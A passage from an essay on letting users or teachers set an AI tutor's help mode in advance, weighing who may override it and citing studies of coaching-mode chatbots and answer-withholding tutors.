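A better reply to the objection is to let people choose the assistant's mode before they are tempted. A woman could ask for hints on her statistics exercises and finished answers for everything else. If the assistant then withheld a solution, it would be respecting her judgement by doing what she had asked. Like any limit that people set in advance, this won't help those who overestimate their self-control.

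Even a mode that people can leave at any time may have some effect. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, the chatbot stayed in coaching mode after the writing mode unlocked, until the person chose to switch. Of the 98 people in the attempt-first group who unlocked the writing mode, 52 never made a request in it. But these participants were paid and had no deadline. A student with an essay due at midnight would be more likely to switch, just when she most needs to stay in coaching mode.

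How well the mode holds depends on who can override it.

| Who can override it | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user, at once | She can respond to an emergency | She can also give in at once |
| The user, from the next day | She decides with less temptation | She may miss a deadline that someone has moved up |
| A teacher | The student can't talk her way out | The teacher may be unavailable, or wrong about what she needs |

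It makes sense for a teacher to control how much help students get with coursework, because the marks are supposed to show what the student can do. In *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026), the tutor gives increasingly full hints but solves a live exercise only if the instructor allows it. The software decides how much help to permit from records of the student's progress and ignores what she types, so she can't get more help by arguing. Its designers also treat too much refusal as a failure, because frustrated students will return to ordinary chatbots.

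Adults working on their own goals should have the final say, and a next-day override seems the best starting point. A company should not make the mode stricter than the user asked for, and urgent questions about health or safety should get a direct answer in any mode. An employer has a weaker case than a teacher for setting the mode, because the purpose of work is usually to get something done rather than to teach. An exception is a trainee who will later have to catch the AI's mistakes as part of the job.

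The next-day rule still needs a way to handle emergencies. A company might allow one immediate override a month, but this would recreate the problem of the student who may use AI on only one of four assignments. If she expects to give in sooner or later, she may use the override on the first tempting task and have none left for a real emergency. Requiring approval from another person, such as a friend or study partner, would make the override harder to waste. But she would have to choose that person in advance, and someone who has hidden her AI use out of shame may not want to ask.
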